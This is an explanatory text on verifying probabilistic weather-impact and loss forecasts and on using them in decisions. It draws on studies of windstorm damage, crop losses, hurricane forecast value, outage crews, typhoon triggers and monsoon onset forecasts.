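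Even tier 1 requires choosing a yardstick. In *Extreme Weather Bench*, a set of test cases for weather models, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) use station measurements and storm reports where they can and the ERA5 reanalysis elsewhere. They point out that ERA5 has known biases and that its rainfall often differs greatly from rain gauge measurements. A reanalysis is also partly a model product, so an AI model trained on ERA5 has an advantage when ERA5 is the reference.

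Tier 2 needs no claims, so a forecaster can run it every day and in places where nobody records losses. An insurer that also compares the modelled loss from observed weather with the recorded loss can check how the errors combine. For logarithms of the loss, let A be the modelled loss from forecast weather (for example, the ensemble median), B the modelled loss from observed weather and R the recorded loss. Then

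A − R = (A − B) + (B − R).

If the weather errors A − B and the damage errors B − R are unrelated and average zero, their mean squares add up to the mean square of A − R. If those two mean squares are 1.0 and 0.5 but the mean square of A − R is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the errors must partly offset each other, as they would if the forecast gusts were too weak and the damage curve too high. Correcting the gusts would then improve the result of tier 2 but could worsen that of tier 3.

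Morse and colleagues used the 63-member seasonal ensemble from DEMETER, a European project that combined seven climate models with nine members each. They ran a malaria model on each member's daily temperature and rain at four grid points in southern Africa for 1987 to 2001, and once more on ECMWF's reanalysis as the reference. The malaria model simulates how mosquitoes breed, how the parasite grows inside them and how people become infected. The table gives Brier skill scores, relative to the long-run frequency, for forecasts of whether a three-month average is above its median.

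| Forecast started | Months forecast | Rain | Temperature | Modelled malaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | February to April | −0.01 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| February | March to May | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| February | May to July | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The February forecasts of malaria have more skill than the forecasts of either weather variable that drives the model. Morse and colleagues suggest that the starting conditions help. Every run begins with the previous two years of reanalysis weather, and the rains in this region peak in February, so the mosquito population that will spread malaria in March to May has already begun to grow, identically in the forecast and in the "truth". This fits the lack of skill in the November malaria forecasts, which were made before most of the rainy season.

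A fairer reference would be the same malaria model started from the same conditions and run on the weather of randomly chosen past years. Skill against that reference would measure what the weather forecast adds. The same issue arises in flood forecasting, where a river model that starts with wet ground can have skill without any useful rain forecast.

The score of 0.46 measures agreement between two sets of runs of the same model and uses no patient data. Morse and colleagues did not attempt tier 3, because most parts of Africa lack clinical records of sufficient quality and because the model's malaria season was slightly later than on another project's map. The test also covers only 15 years at four points in a row, and those points share much of their weather.

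### Swiss building damage against Zurich claims

The canton of Zurich is an unusually good place for tier 3, because building insurance is compulsory there and a single public insurer covers all 300,000 buildings. However, the claims cover only building damage.

*Building damage impact forecasting for winter windstorms in Switzerland* (Röösli and Bresch, 2021) describes a system that publishes a daily probabilistic forecast of building damage. It runs the gust ensemble of MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, through CLIMADA, an open-source impact model. Röösli and Bresch compared forecasts made two days ahead with the Zurich insurer's daily claims. For six winter storms, including Burglind in January 2018, they judged four forecasts successes, one a miss and one a false alarm.

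The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about calibration. Four successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. *The impact of winter storms in Switzerland* (Röösli, 2021) reports that the forecasts for most of the severe winter storm days had the right order of magnitude, but such forecasts can still be wrong by a factor of several. Sorting forecasts into successes and misses also discards their probabilities. A forecast that gives a 20% chance of severe damage isn't a false alarm just because none occurs.

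The system did worse outside winter. Thunderstorms led to more misses and false alarms because their location is hard to forecast two days ahead. Foehn, a warm wind that descends from the Alps, led to many false alarms, which Röösli and Bresch attribute to gust forecasts that were probably too strong. Comparing the forecast gusts with station measurements would test that explanation without claims data.

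The Zurich insurer has also built its own system. Steinfeld's *Are we prepared for the next winterstorm Lothar?* describes how it runs 11 ensemble members at high resolution and simulates 1,000 times which buildings the wind damages, so the forecast includes some damage uncertainty. Steinfeld reports that its estimates of damage and the number of affected buildings are accurate when checked against claims. But the insurer also fitted the damage relation to past claims, so this agreement is weak evidence unless the test covers other storms.

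Few places could repeat these comparisons. Röösli cites a survey of 32 European weather services, almost two thirds of which neither systematically collected data on the effects of weather nor worked with partners who did.

### Florida crop losses on years left out of the fit

Yu and colleagues' Florida model predicts the fraction of each crop group's value that a hurricane, freeze or drought destroys in a county. For hurricanes, it combines wind and rain into an index, then adjusts for each crop's sensitivity and how much of the crop is in the field on that date. The researchers tested the model on insurance records from 2004 to 2024, predicting each year with crop sensitivities fitted to the other years.

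The predicted hurricane losses over all years came within 2% of the recorded total. This agreement overstates the model's accuracy, because errors in different years cancelled. In the ten years with the largest losses, predictions ranged from 0.65 to 1.52 times the recorded loss. Resampling the years gave a 95% interval of 0.86 to 1.24 for the ratio of the totals.

They then used production records, which, unlike the insurance data, include uninsured growers. For pairs of counties in the same hurricane season, they checked whether the county with the larger predicted citrus loss also had the larger fall in production. The model ordered 68% of 493 pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The insurance records ordered only 75% of the same pairs correctly, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also have scored 75%, and 68% looks better compared with that than with 100%. Neither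 record measures storm losses exactly, because the insurance data omit uninsured growers and production can also fall for other reasons, such as tree disease.

The model also gives the probability that insured growers receive any payout. In 1,660 county-months with a storm, its Brier score was 0.177, compared with 0.224 for the historical frequency, a skill of 21%. When Yu and colleagues sorted these cases into ten groups by forecast probability, the observed frequency was within 8 percentage points of the forecast in every group. If the 166 cases in each group were independent, the standard error would be up to 4 points, so the probabilities are consistent with good calibration. But many counties share a storm, so the cases are not independent, the true standard error is larger, and the test would not detect moderate miscalibration.

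All of these loss checks use observed weather, so they test the damage relation but not the forecast. To test the forecast, Yu and colleagues' tier 2 compared losses modelled from forecast weather with losses modelled from observed weather. The ratio was 0.90 to 1.23 at lead times of up to two days for hurricanes, three for freezes and seven for dry heat. The hurricane part of that check used forecast wind but observed rain. When both were forecast, the ratio for 12 recent storms was 0.84. These results can't simply be combined with the insurance tests into an end-to-end score, because the weather and damage errors may be related. An end-to-end test, which is still missing, would run archived forecasts through the model and compare the predicted losses with payouts.

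The evidence for freezes is weaker. The model predicted losses two to five times smaller than the reported ones in extreme events.

### Heat deaths and displaced people

Records of heat deaths are largely modeled, because death certificates rarely name heat as the cause. Researchers instead estimate heat deaths with a fitted curve that relates daily deaths to temperature. Comparing a forecast of heat deaths in Europe with such an estimate is therefore a tier 2 test, even if it is labeled otherwise. A tier 3 test needs recorded deaths from all causes, which also vary by chance. If a region normally has 100 deaths a day and heat adds five, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 10 from chance alone, so it takes about 16 hot days for the extra deaths to reach two standard errors.

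Pui Man Kam and colleagues published a forecast of displacement by tropical cyclones in 2024, also built on CLIMADA. They found that the weather matters most at longer lead times and people's vulnerability matters most shortly before landfall, much as in the studies of power cuts. Counts of displaced people are difficult to use for judging forecasts, because they often include people who evacuated before the storm. If more people trust a warning and leave, the recorded displacement rises even though the warning made them safer.

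### Forecasts that change the loss

Displacement is an extreme case of a general difficulty. People board up windows, move cars, lay sandbags and reinforce levees in response to forecasts, so the loss that occurs differs from what the weather alone would have caused. As the economist Renato Molina says in the Water Environment Federation's *Study* (2024), "all damages are confounded with adaptation".

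Molina and Rudik, in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2026), measured how forecast errors affected damage from the 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For every county and storm, they reconstructed the official wind forecasts from one, two and three days before landfall and averaged them. They compared counties that had the same actual wind and rain but different forecast errors, allowing for fixed differences between counties and for anything that affected a whole state in a given storm. If forecasts did not change what people do, or if people's precautions did not work, forecast errors would make no difference to damage.

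When the forecast wind was 10 metres per second too low, damage in a county was 177 million dollars higher than with a perfect forecast, or about 10% of the county's annual economic output. Federal spending on recovery was also 23 million dollars higher. Counties forecast to have hurricane-force winds received 36 million dollars more in federal protective funds than counties forecast to have weaker winds.

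The comparison has weak points. Molina and Rudik had no data on storm surge, and counties on a storm's unexpected path may have had more surge than others with the same wind. They also acknowledge that poorer or less affected counties may underreport damage, and that this underreporting could be related to the forecast errors. Underforecasts this large are also rare. Errors of 8 to 10 metres per second made up about 1.7% of the observations in the paper's February 2026 version.

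To value better forecasts, they related costs to the squared forecast error. If each unit of squared error costs β and the errors have standard deviation σ, the expected cost is βσ², and a small reduction in σ saves 2βσ per unit of reduction. With β at 5.2 million dollars and σ at 1.4 metres per second, the saving is about 15 million dollars per county and hurricane for each metre per second. The calculation assumes that people choose the precautions that minimise their expected costs. Nearly all the estimated benefit goes to counties with hurricane-force winds.

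Wind forecasts improved much faster after 2007, when the US government began a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Molina and Rudik estimate that this faster progress cut total hurricane costs by 23%, or about 2 billion dollars per hurricane. The February version of their paper gave 19%, and it gave 220 million dollars instead of 177 million for the 10-metre underforecast. Between the two versions, the sample's share of all US deaths from natural hazards fell from about 40% to 29%, so the damage records probably changed as well. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction.

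An impact model fitted to past losses reflects the precautions people took in response to past forecasts. If forecasts then improve, people take better precautions and the model predicts too much damage. If the 23% is accurate, a model fitted to losses under the older, slower rate of improvement would overpredict losses by about 30% (1/0.77 ≈ 1.30). The effect is probably smaller for European winter storms, because householders can do little to protect a tiled roof in a day.

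### A useful warning or an overforecast

Successful warnings reduce losses, so recorded losses collect in the low ranks of the histogram, just as they do when the forecast is too high. The usual response is to correct the forecast downwards, which can do harm if people act on the forecast loss itself.

Suppose a storm would cause 100 million euros of damage if nobody prepared, and each million in the published forecast leads people to prevent 0.3 million of damage. A forecast of 100 million then leads to a loss of 70 million, so it looks too high. If the forecaster publishes 70 million for the next identical storm, people prepare less and the loss is 79 million. Publishing 79 million gives a loss of 76 million, and repeated corrections settle at about 77 million, where forecast and loss agree. The forecast is now calibrated, but the damage is about 7 million higher than it was with the forecast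 of 100 million.

Molina and Rudik found that overforecasts slightly reduced damage, but this does not justify exaggerating forecasts. They warn that unnecessary precautions cost money and that people may stop trusting the forecasts. Damage records leave out both effects. FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a newer model by the statistician Sneh Gulati and the meteorologist Buck Sampson that adds injuries, evacuation costs and the long-term consequences of forecast errors. The honest solution is for the forecaster to state whether the predicted loss assumes the usual precautions or no special ones.

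To find out whether warnings or a bias caused the low losses, the forecaster can start with tier 2, which people's behaviour can't affect because it compares two modelled losses. If the losses modelled from the forecast agree on average with those modelled from the observed weather, the weather forecast isn't the cause. The forecaster can then use Molina and Rudik's idea of comparing well-forecast storms with surprises. The table below uses invented numbers to show the recorded loss as a share of the loss modelled from observed weather.

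| Explanation | Storms with a good warning | Storms that surprised people |
|---|---|---|
| The damage curve is too high | 70% | 70% |
| Precautions reduced the loss | 70% | 100% |

The modelled loss in this comparison should come from a damage curve that doesn't already include the effect of warnings, which is hard to arrange if the curve was fitted to past losses. The difference between the columns is still informative, since a curve fitted to a mixture of storms would overestimate losses after good warnings and underestimate them after surprises. Storms that surprise forecasters may also differ in other ways, such as strengthening quickly or being very small, so the forecaster should compare storms with similar observed gusts. An insurer may have only a handful of surprises in its records, and within one region the scatter could hide even a real difference.

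The type of damage can also help show whether precautions explain a shortfall in claims. After a warning, owners can move cars and garden furniture, but not a roof or a forest. If claims after good warnings fall short of the predicted losses for cars but not for roofs, precautions are the likelier explanation.

Sometimes the forecaster can choose a record that warnings hardly affect. A power network operator who sends out repair crews before a storm shortens the power cuts but doesn't stop trees from falling on the lines. The number of faults is therefore a better test of the impact model than the hours customers spend without power. An insurer can't get such a record by keeping its loss forecast private, because its customers still hear the public weather forecast, which usually warns of the same storms.

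## Using the distribution to decide

Someone who receives a loss forecast usually has to decide, before the weather arrives, whether to act. A network operator can call in repair crews, an insurer can warn its customers, and a wind farm owner has to promise tomorrow's output to the market. A simple rule turns a probability into a yes-or-no decision, although Richardson notes in *Predictability and economic value* that people commonly believe probabilities are no use for such decisions.

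### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a network operator can keep extra crews on standby for a weekend for 30,000 euros. If a storm causes more than 50 faults, the crews cut the operator's loss from 400,000 to 200,000 euros, and otherwise they are no help. Write p for the probability of such a storm, C for the cost of the crews and L for the loss they avoid. Standby costs C for certain, while going without it costs an avoidable loss of pL on average. The operator should therefore pay for the crews if

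p > C/L.

L is the 200,000 euros that the crews would save, not the whole loss, so the threshold is 15%. Over 100 weekends with a 20% chance of such a storm, standby costs 3 million euros and avoids losses of 4 million, even though the crews have nothing to do on 80 of those weekends. Good decisions can therefore produce a high share of false alarms.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If storms occur 20% of the time when the forecast gives a 12% chance, the operator will leave the crews at home on some weekends when they would have been worth their cost.

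### Mean, probability or quantile

For a loss of varying size, the operator's single L becomes a saving S(x) that depends on the loss x, and the action is worthwhile if the average saving over the loss distribution exceeds the cost:

E[S(X)] > C.

Suppose a measure costs 0.5 million euros and prevents 20% of whatever loss the ten-member storm causes. The ensemble's mean loss is 8.05 million, so the expected saving is 1.61 million and the insurer should take the measure. An insurer who ran the impact model once, at the mean gust, would get a loss of 1.25 million and a saving of 0.25 million, and would wrongly turn the measure down.

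The measure saves more than it costs in only three of the ten members, those with losses above 2.5 million. Without the strongest member, the expected saving would be 0.49 million, just below the cost. The decision therefore depends on whether that member belongs in the forecast.

A limit on the saving also changes the answer. If the available roofers can save at most 1 million euros, the expected saving falls to 0.38 million and the measure is no longer worthwhile, although the mean loss is the same.

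| Decision | What it needs from the forecast | Value in the ten-member storm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to take a measure that prevents a fixed share of any loss | Mean | 8.05 million euros |
| Whether to call a team that saves a fixed sum if the loss exceeds 10 million | Probability of exceeding 10 million | 20% |
| How much cash to have ready, if each euro short costs three times as much as each euro too many | 75% quantile | 5.12 million euros |

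The quantile in the last row is the reserve that minimises expected cost. If each missing euro costs u and each spare euro costs v, adding a euro to the reserve saves u when the loss is larger than the reserve and costs v when it isn't. The expected saving equals the expected cost when the probability of a loss no larger than the reserve is u/(u + v), which is 75% when u is three times v. Doubling the largest loss in the ensemble would raise the mean to 13.9 million but leave this quantile unchanged.

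A wind farm owner has a similar problem. Suppose the owner earns one euro for each unit of electricity promised, pays a penalty for each promised unit not delivered and gets nothing for a surplus. With a penalty of 2 euros, the best promise is the median of the forecast output, and with 4 euros it is the 25% quantile. With the 4-euro penalty, the owner should therefore promise less when the forecast gets wider, even if its mean stays the same. *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts* (Tankov and Tinsi, 2021) models a wind power trader who keeps adjusting their position as the mean and width of the forecast change. In simulations, this trader earned 5% more than one who used only single-value forecasts.

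All these rules treat a loss of 50 million euros as 50 times as bad as a loss of 1 million, but for an insurer that could go bankrupt it is much worse than that. One way to account for this is to maximise the average logarithm of the remaining capital, which treats halving the capital as equally bad however much the insurer has. The reinsurance contract described earlier covers losses between 10 and 30 million and pays 2.33 million on average in this storm. Under this rule, an insurer with 700 million euros of capital would pay up to about 2.5 million for it, and one with 70 million would pay up to about 6 million. The smaller insurer's choice depends mainly on the probabilities of the very largest losses, where the forecast is least reliable.

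### Relative economic value

Forecasters rarely know their users' costs, so they often calculate a forecast's value for every possible ratio of cost to loss. Let α be the ratio C/L and s the long-run frequency of the event, and measure all expenses as fractions of L. A user without a forecast either always protects, at an expense of α, or never does, at an average expense of s, and picks the cheaper option. A perfect forecast would lead the user to protect only when the event occurs, at an average expense of αs. If decisions based on the actual forecast cost E on average, the relative economic value is

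V = [min(α, s) − E] / [min(α, s) − αs].

A value of 1 means the forecast is as useful as a perfect one, 0 means it saves nothing, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore it.

In the scoring section's invented year, losses above 1 million euros occurred on 36 of 360 days. A weather warning covered 40 winter days, and such losses occurred on 24 of them. A user can treat the warning as a yes or no, or convert it into frequencies of such losses: 60% on days with a warning, 8.6% on other winter days and 0% in summer.

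| Cost-loss ratio | Value of the yes-or-no warning | Value of the frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.86 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | −0.37 | 0 |

Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.02 should protect on every winter day, which the frequencies show but the yes-or-no warning alone doesn't. At a ratio of 0.7, protecting never pays, because a loss follows only 60% of the warnings. The yes-or-no warning has value for ratios between about 0.04 and 0.6, while no user does worse with a calibrated probability than with no forecast.

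For a yes-or-no forecast, V is highest when α equals s, because a user with that α gains least from always or never protecting. V then equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, here 67% − 5% = 62%. So when a loss is rare, the forecast most benefits users whose protection costs very little compared with the loss.

Zhu (2001) found that an ensemble could benefit a much wider range of users than a single forecast of similar or higher resolution, and ECMWF found its ensemble more valuable than its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, the AI ensemble's one-day forecasts had value at ratios from 0.01 to 0.89, compared with about 0.06 to 0.56 for a single AI forecast. For strong winds (the windiest 10% of the local record), the ensemble's range was only 0.04 to 0.25, and neither forecast had any value from the seventh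 day onward.

Users with very small ratios are the hardest to serve. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that, for rain and wind speed, the models it compares have little value at ratios below 0.01. This is probably partly because counting members cannot produce the very small probabilities these users need.

Published values are usually somewhat too high. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, follows the common practice of trying every probability threshold for each ratio and reporting the best result. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, points out that real users must choose their threshold from past forecasts, so they may get less than this potential value.

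The Brier score is twice the average extra expense of using the forecast instead of a perfect one, if users' ratios α are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each user protects when the forecast probability p exceeds α. If the event occurs, users with ratios above p fail to protect and lose 1 − α more than they would have with a perfect forecast. If it doesn't occur, users with ratios below p waste α. Averaged over all users, the extra expense is (1 − p)²/2 in the first case and p²/2 in the second. A forecast can therefore have the better Brier score and still be worse for a user with a ratio of 0.02, because that user has very little weight in the average.

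### Decision calibration

Users also need to know whether an action will cost what the forecast leads them to expect. If the insurer takes the measure in the ten-member storm, its expected total cost is 0.5 million plus 80% of 8.05 million, or 6.94 million euros. A forecast is decision calibrated if, over many decisions, the expected cost of the chosen actions matches the cost incurred:

average of E[c(a, X)] = average of c(a, x).

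Here a is the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, c is its cost, X is the forecast loss and x is the loss that occurs. This condition is weaker than full calibration. An insurer who acts only on losses above 10 million euros needs the right probability of a loss above that level, and errors in the distribution below it don't matter.

Raeth and Ludwig measure decision calibration with a cost gap, the absolute difference between expected and incurred costs. They calculate the gap for each forecast before averaging, because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. As a result, even a perfect probabilistic forecast has a gap, and a worse forecast can have a smaller one. For example, if the insurer does nothing about a possible loss of fixed size, the gap is proportional to the absolute-error penalty from the scoring section, which rewards forecasters for reporting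 probabilities they don't believe. The incurred cost is a proper score, so it is the safer of their two measures for ranking forecasts.

### Two ensembles and three decisions

Raeth and Ludwig compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI diffusion model trained on reanalysis data. Both ensembles had 50 members. They tested forecasts for Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead, on a 1.5-degree grid.

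In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop. The crop dies below a threshold temperature, which ranges from −4 to 4°C, is safe 3 degrees or more above it, and is partly damaged in between. A weight r between 0 and 1 sets the loss from failing to protect, and 1 − r the loss from protecting needlessly. Ignoring partial damage, the farmer should protect when the chance of frost exceeds 1 − r. In the heat task, which has the same form with thresholds from 30 to 38°C, a city decides whether to protect vulnerable people.

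In the wind task, the owner of an offshore wind farm promises between 10% and 100% of full output, in steps of 10%, or switches the turbines off. The owner earns more by promising more but pays a penalty for any shortfall. Raeth and Ludwig set this penalty at three levels.

The two ensembles had similar CRPS for temperature and wind. For the midnight temperatures used in the frost task, the AI ensemble was slightly worse at 7 and 10 days, and its spread was further below its errors. The costs of the decisions differed much more than these measures did.

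| Decision | Lead time | AI ensemble's cost gap compared with the physical one | AI ensemble's incurred cost compared with the physical one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low thresholds (hardy crops) | 15 days | Up to 19% smaller | Up to 15% lower |
| Frost, high thresholds (sensitive crops) | 15 days | Up to 15% larger | Up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high thresholds | 10 days | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |
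| Wind power | 1 day | Small differences, smaller gap at the highest penalty | Slightly lower |

For frost, moving the threshold by a few degrees reversed the ranking for both the incurred cost and the cost gap. Bias was probably not the main cause. The PIT histograms showed no bias at the lead times with the largest differences, and the differences in the cost gap remained when both kinds of mistake cost the same. For heat, the AI ensemble had a larger advantage around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

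The wind decision, unlike the other two, depends on the whole range of wind speeds. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is why its results stayed closer to the CRPS. They also found that the gaps shrank at long lead times when penalties were high, but only because the owner then often switches the turbines off, which has a fixed cost and therefore no gap.

The percentages come from a single year and are the largest differences among many combinations of threshold and cost, so a typical farmer would see less. Raeth and Ludwig also used different reference data for each ensemble, ECMWF's analysis for the physical one and ERA5 for the AI one. Frost forecasts at 15 days contain little information about any particular night, so that result may mostly reflect how well each ensemble reproduces the usual frequency of cold nights. Still, it is good evidence that an average score over all temperatures can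 hide differences that matter to one user.

Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions because they could not find an existing one for any weather decision. They suggest that real cost functions are often commercially or politically sensitive. They designed theirs to represent plausible classes of users, and they recommend that actual users supply their own costs. An insurer is well placed to do this because its policies and reinsurance contracts already state most of its costs.

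### When to call in repair crews

American utilities borrow repair crews from one another before big storms. Because they compete for the same crews, a utility that asks early gets more of them but has to rely on a less accurate forecast. Golkar and colleagues, whose county outage forecasts appeared earlier, studied this tradeoff for requests made one to five days ahead.

The weather forecasts came from GraphCast and FourCastNet, two AI models that each make a single forecast, so there was no ensemble. The probabilities come from the outage model, a set of decision trees fitted to forecast weather, whose scatter already includes the forecast errors. The predicted event is an outage that affects at least 5% of a county's homes for a day or more. The outage model was fitted to data from 2022, tuned on 2023 and tested on 2024.

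To turn the forecasts into decisions, researchers placed imaginary crews in the 10% of counties with the highest forecast probabilities. They then measured what share of the outage burden fell in those counties during the 72 six-hour periods with the most outages.

| Crews committed | Share of all outages | Share of outages that began within the past 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 36% | 51% |
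| 2 days ahead | 33% | 47% |
| 3 days ahead | 32% | 43% |
| 5 days ahead | 24% | 35% |

For all outages, perfect foresight would have captured 89%, and placing crews by each county's past outage frequency would have captured 19%. The forecasts are clearly useful, but even one day ahead they achieve only about a quarter of the possible gain.

Committing all the crews three days ahead captured 32% of the outages, compared with 26% for a request made one day ahead that secured only 60% of the crews. The two choices would capture the same share if the later request secured 83% of the crews. A utility can compare that threshold with its own experience of borrowing crews, although the threshold's 95% interval runs from 63% to 100% because the test covers only 18 weeks with storms.

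Better predictions did not clearly lead to better placement of crews. Adding soil moisture, tree cover, snow and similar data improved the prediction of outages one day ahead by 17.5%, but the share captured rose by only 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.9. At five days, the share fell by 2.4 points. One reason is that the crews' locations depend only on the top tenth of the ranking, so ordering the other counties better doesn't affect placement. Another is that the share captured is measured over 72 periods, which makes it much noisier than a measure of prediction based on millions of county records. The one-day interval includes useful gains, so the extra data could still help a utility.

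Golkar and colleagues also measured how much apparent skill a common data error can create. A researcher who matches weather and outage records by date will compute "rain over the past three days" up to the time of the outage. When a forecast is issued five days before the outage, none of that rain has fallen yet. They deliberately built a model with this error. Using only land-surface data, it seemed to predict outages five days ahead better than the weather forecasts did. Ending the three-day window when the forecast was issued cut the model's skill by 42% to 53%, depending on lead time, and left the model no better than each county's long-run outage frequency.

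Impact modelers can check for this error by correlating each predictor's value when the forecast is issued with its value when the loss occurs. For three-day rain, the correlation fell from 0.78 one day ahead to 0.05 at five days, while for soil moisture it stayed above 0.9. A predictor with a low correlation needs to exclude any data from after the issue time.

The study's 90% intervals for outage severity covered 86% of events overall but only 48% of tropical cyclone events. Golkar and colleagues used a conformal method, which widens the intervals until they cover 90% of outcomes in a separate calibration year. It therefore fails if later years bring a different mix of storms. Setting the width separately for each type of hazard raised coverage for cyclones to 79% and made the intervals 11% wider on average. The researchers call this adjustment only a diagnostic because they took the hazard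 type from reports written after the storms. That seems a small obstacle to using it for hurricanes, since a utility normally knows days ahead that one is coming.

Relative economic value peaked at 0.38 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.30 for forecasts five days ahead. Both peaks were for users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.02, close to the frequency of outages. Converting these results into money requires assumptions about the value of electricity and how much committing crews earlier speeds up repairs. The estimated gain from committing crews three days ahead instead of five ranged from $4.3 million to $217 million, which is too uncertain to guide a decision.

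### A typhoon trigger in the Philippines

Aid agencies increasingly agree in advance which forecasts will release money, so they don't have to argue about it as a storm approaches. The *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2024) from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) sets out such a plan for typhoons in the Philippines. A damage model built by 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross, runs on the track and intensity of each member of ECMWF's ensemble. The plan starts if, 72 hours before landfall, the forecast meets the conditions in any row of this table.

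| Houses destroyed | Required probability | Houses × probability |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
| More than 160,000 | 60% | 96,000 |
| More than 90,000 | 70% | 63,000 |
| More than 50,000 | 80% | 40,000 |

The Philippine Red Cross then strengthens weak houses, helps farmers harvest early and moves livestock. The plan pays to help 15,000 people however large the typhoon is, so the saving is limited in the same way as with the roofers. The decision depends on the chance that those people are hit, which is higher when the storm destroys more houses. It therefore makes sense to act on a lower probability when the forecast disaster is larger.

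The trigger is still cautious. If 30% of the members predict 500,000 destroyed houses and the rest predict that the typhoon will miss the country, the expected number is 150,000. That is more than in any row, but the forecast doesn't meet any row's conditions. One argument for caution is that money spent on a false alarm may not be available for the next typhoon. Another is that the plan can't be stopped once it has started. *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), from OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, matches its trigger to the funds more directly. It uses the same damage model, with regional thresholds that forecasts are expected to meet about once in 3.4 years.

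Both arrangements were activated for Typhoon Fung-wong, known locally as Uwan, in November 2025. The World Food Programme's (WFP) *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* (2025) reports that the damage model met the OCHA trigger four days before the predicted landfall. WFP began paying 73 dollars to each family that day and reached 210,000 people. The Red Cross plan can also be activated when the national weather service forecasts winds of 185 kilometres per hour, and IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation* (2025) names that forecast, not the damage model, as the trigger for helping 224 households.

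The wind rule is a useful backup because the damage model has missed severe storms. According to the Netherlands Red Cross' *Model Report* (2022), a peer review, the model predicted very low and very high damage poorly. It predicted an extreme event for Typhoon Goni in 2020 only a few hours before landfall. *Forecasting impacts of tropical cyclones with machine learning* (Teklesadik and van den Homberg, 2022) reports that the model did better than a wind-damage curve on past typhoons but can't catch storms that strengthen rapidly after the 72-hour cut-off.

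Nobody will be able to check soon whether the trigger's probabilities are right. By the formula for rare losses, distinguishing a true frequency of 70% from a forecast of 50% takes about 47 forecasts. At one activation every 3.4 years, collecting them would take about 160 years.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025 the Indian government texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would start. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* how they tested the weather models for this purpose. They started with the farmer's decision about when to plant, and used it to choose which quantity to forecast and which errors to count.

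Farmers who plant at the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. An existing definition for farming therefore sets the monsoon's local start at the first five-day wet spell of the usual size for that place, provided that no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Checking for dry spells would require forecasts for a month beyond the start, so Masiwal and colleagues replaced that condition with one based on the usual date when the monsoon reaches Kerala, in India's far south.

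They measured the average error in days and also counted false alarms and missed starts, because planting too early costs a farmer more than a slightly inaccurate date. They ran the models twice a week from May each year, whereas many tests start a model shortly before an event known to have occurred. Such tests hide false alarms, as does scoring only the days with large losses.

The test compared six AI models and ECMWF's physical model with rain gauge records, using the average local start date of the monsoon as the reference forecast. In the main monsoon region, most models' errors were about two days smaller than the reference's for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, and about the same for 16 to 30 days. No model was best on every measure and in every region. The ensembles were generally overconfident, with forecast probabilities above the observed frequencies.

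A monsoon starts only once a year, so the years since the AI models' training data end give very few tests. Masiwal and colleagues also tested forecasts for 1965 to 1978, before most of the models' training data begin, although the starting conditions from that period are less accurate.

The government's system combined two AI models, ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, with historical rainfall statistics to produce calibrated probabilities. The two models were chosen partly for practical reasons. GenCast did well but needed about 100 times as much computing, which made it hard to test over many years.

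These forecasts contain no impact model, so each farmer supplies the costs and losses. Masiwal and colleagues expect a farmer to change crops if there is a 90% chance of a very late monsoon, but perhaps not at 50%. They expect a farmer without savings to wait for a very high probability before planting. In cost-loss terms, these farmers have different thresholds, so a single date could not serve them all.

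The 2025 monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both models' forecasts from 20 May predicted the early rain and the long dry spell after it. The average start date does not show such a pause, so farmers who relied on it could have planted into dry ground. But this was a single season, and the benchmark measures forecast accuracy, not the effect on harvests.
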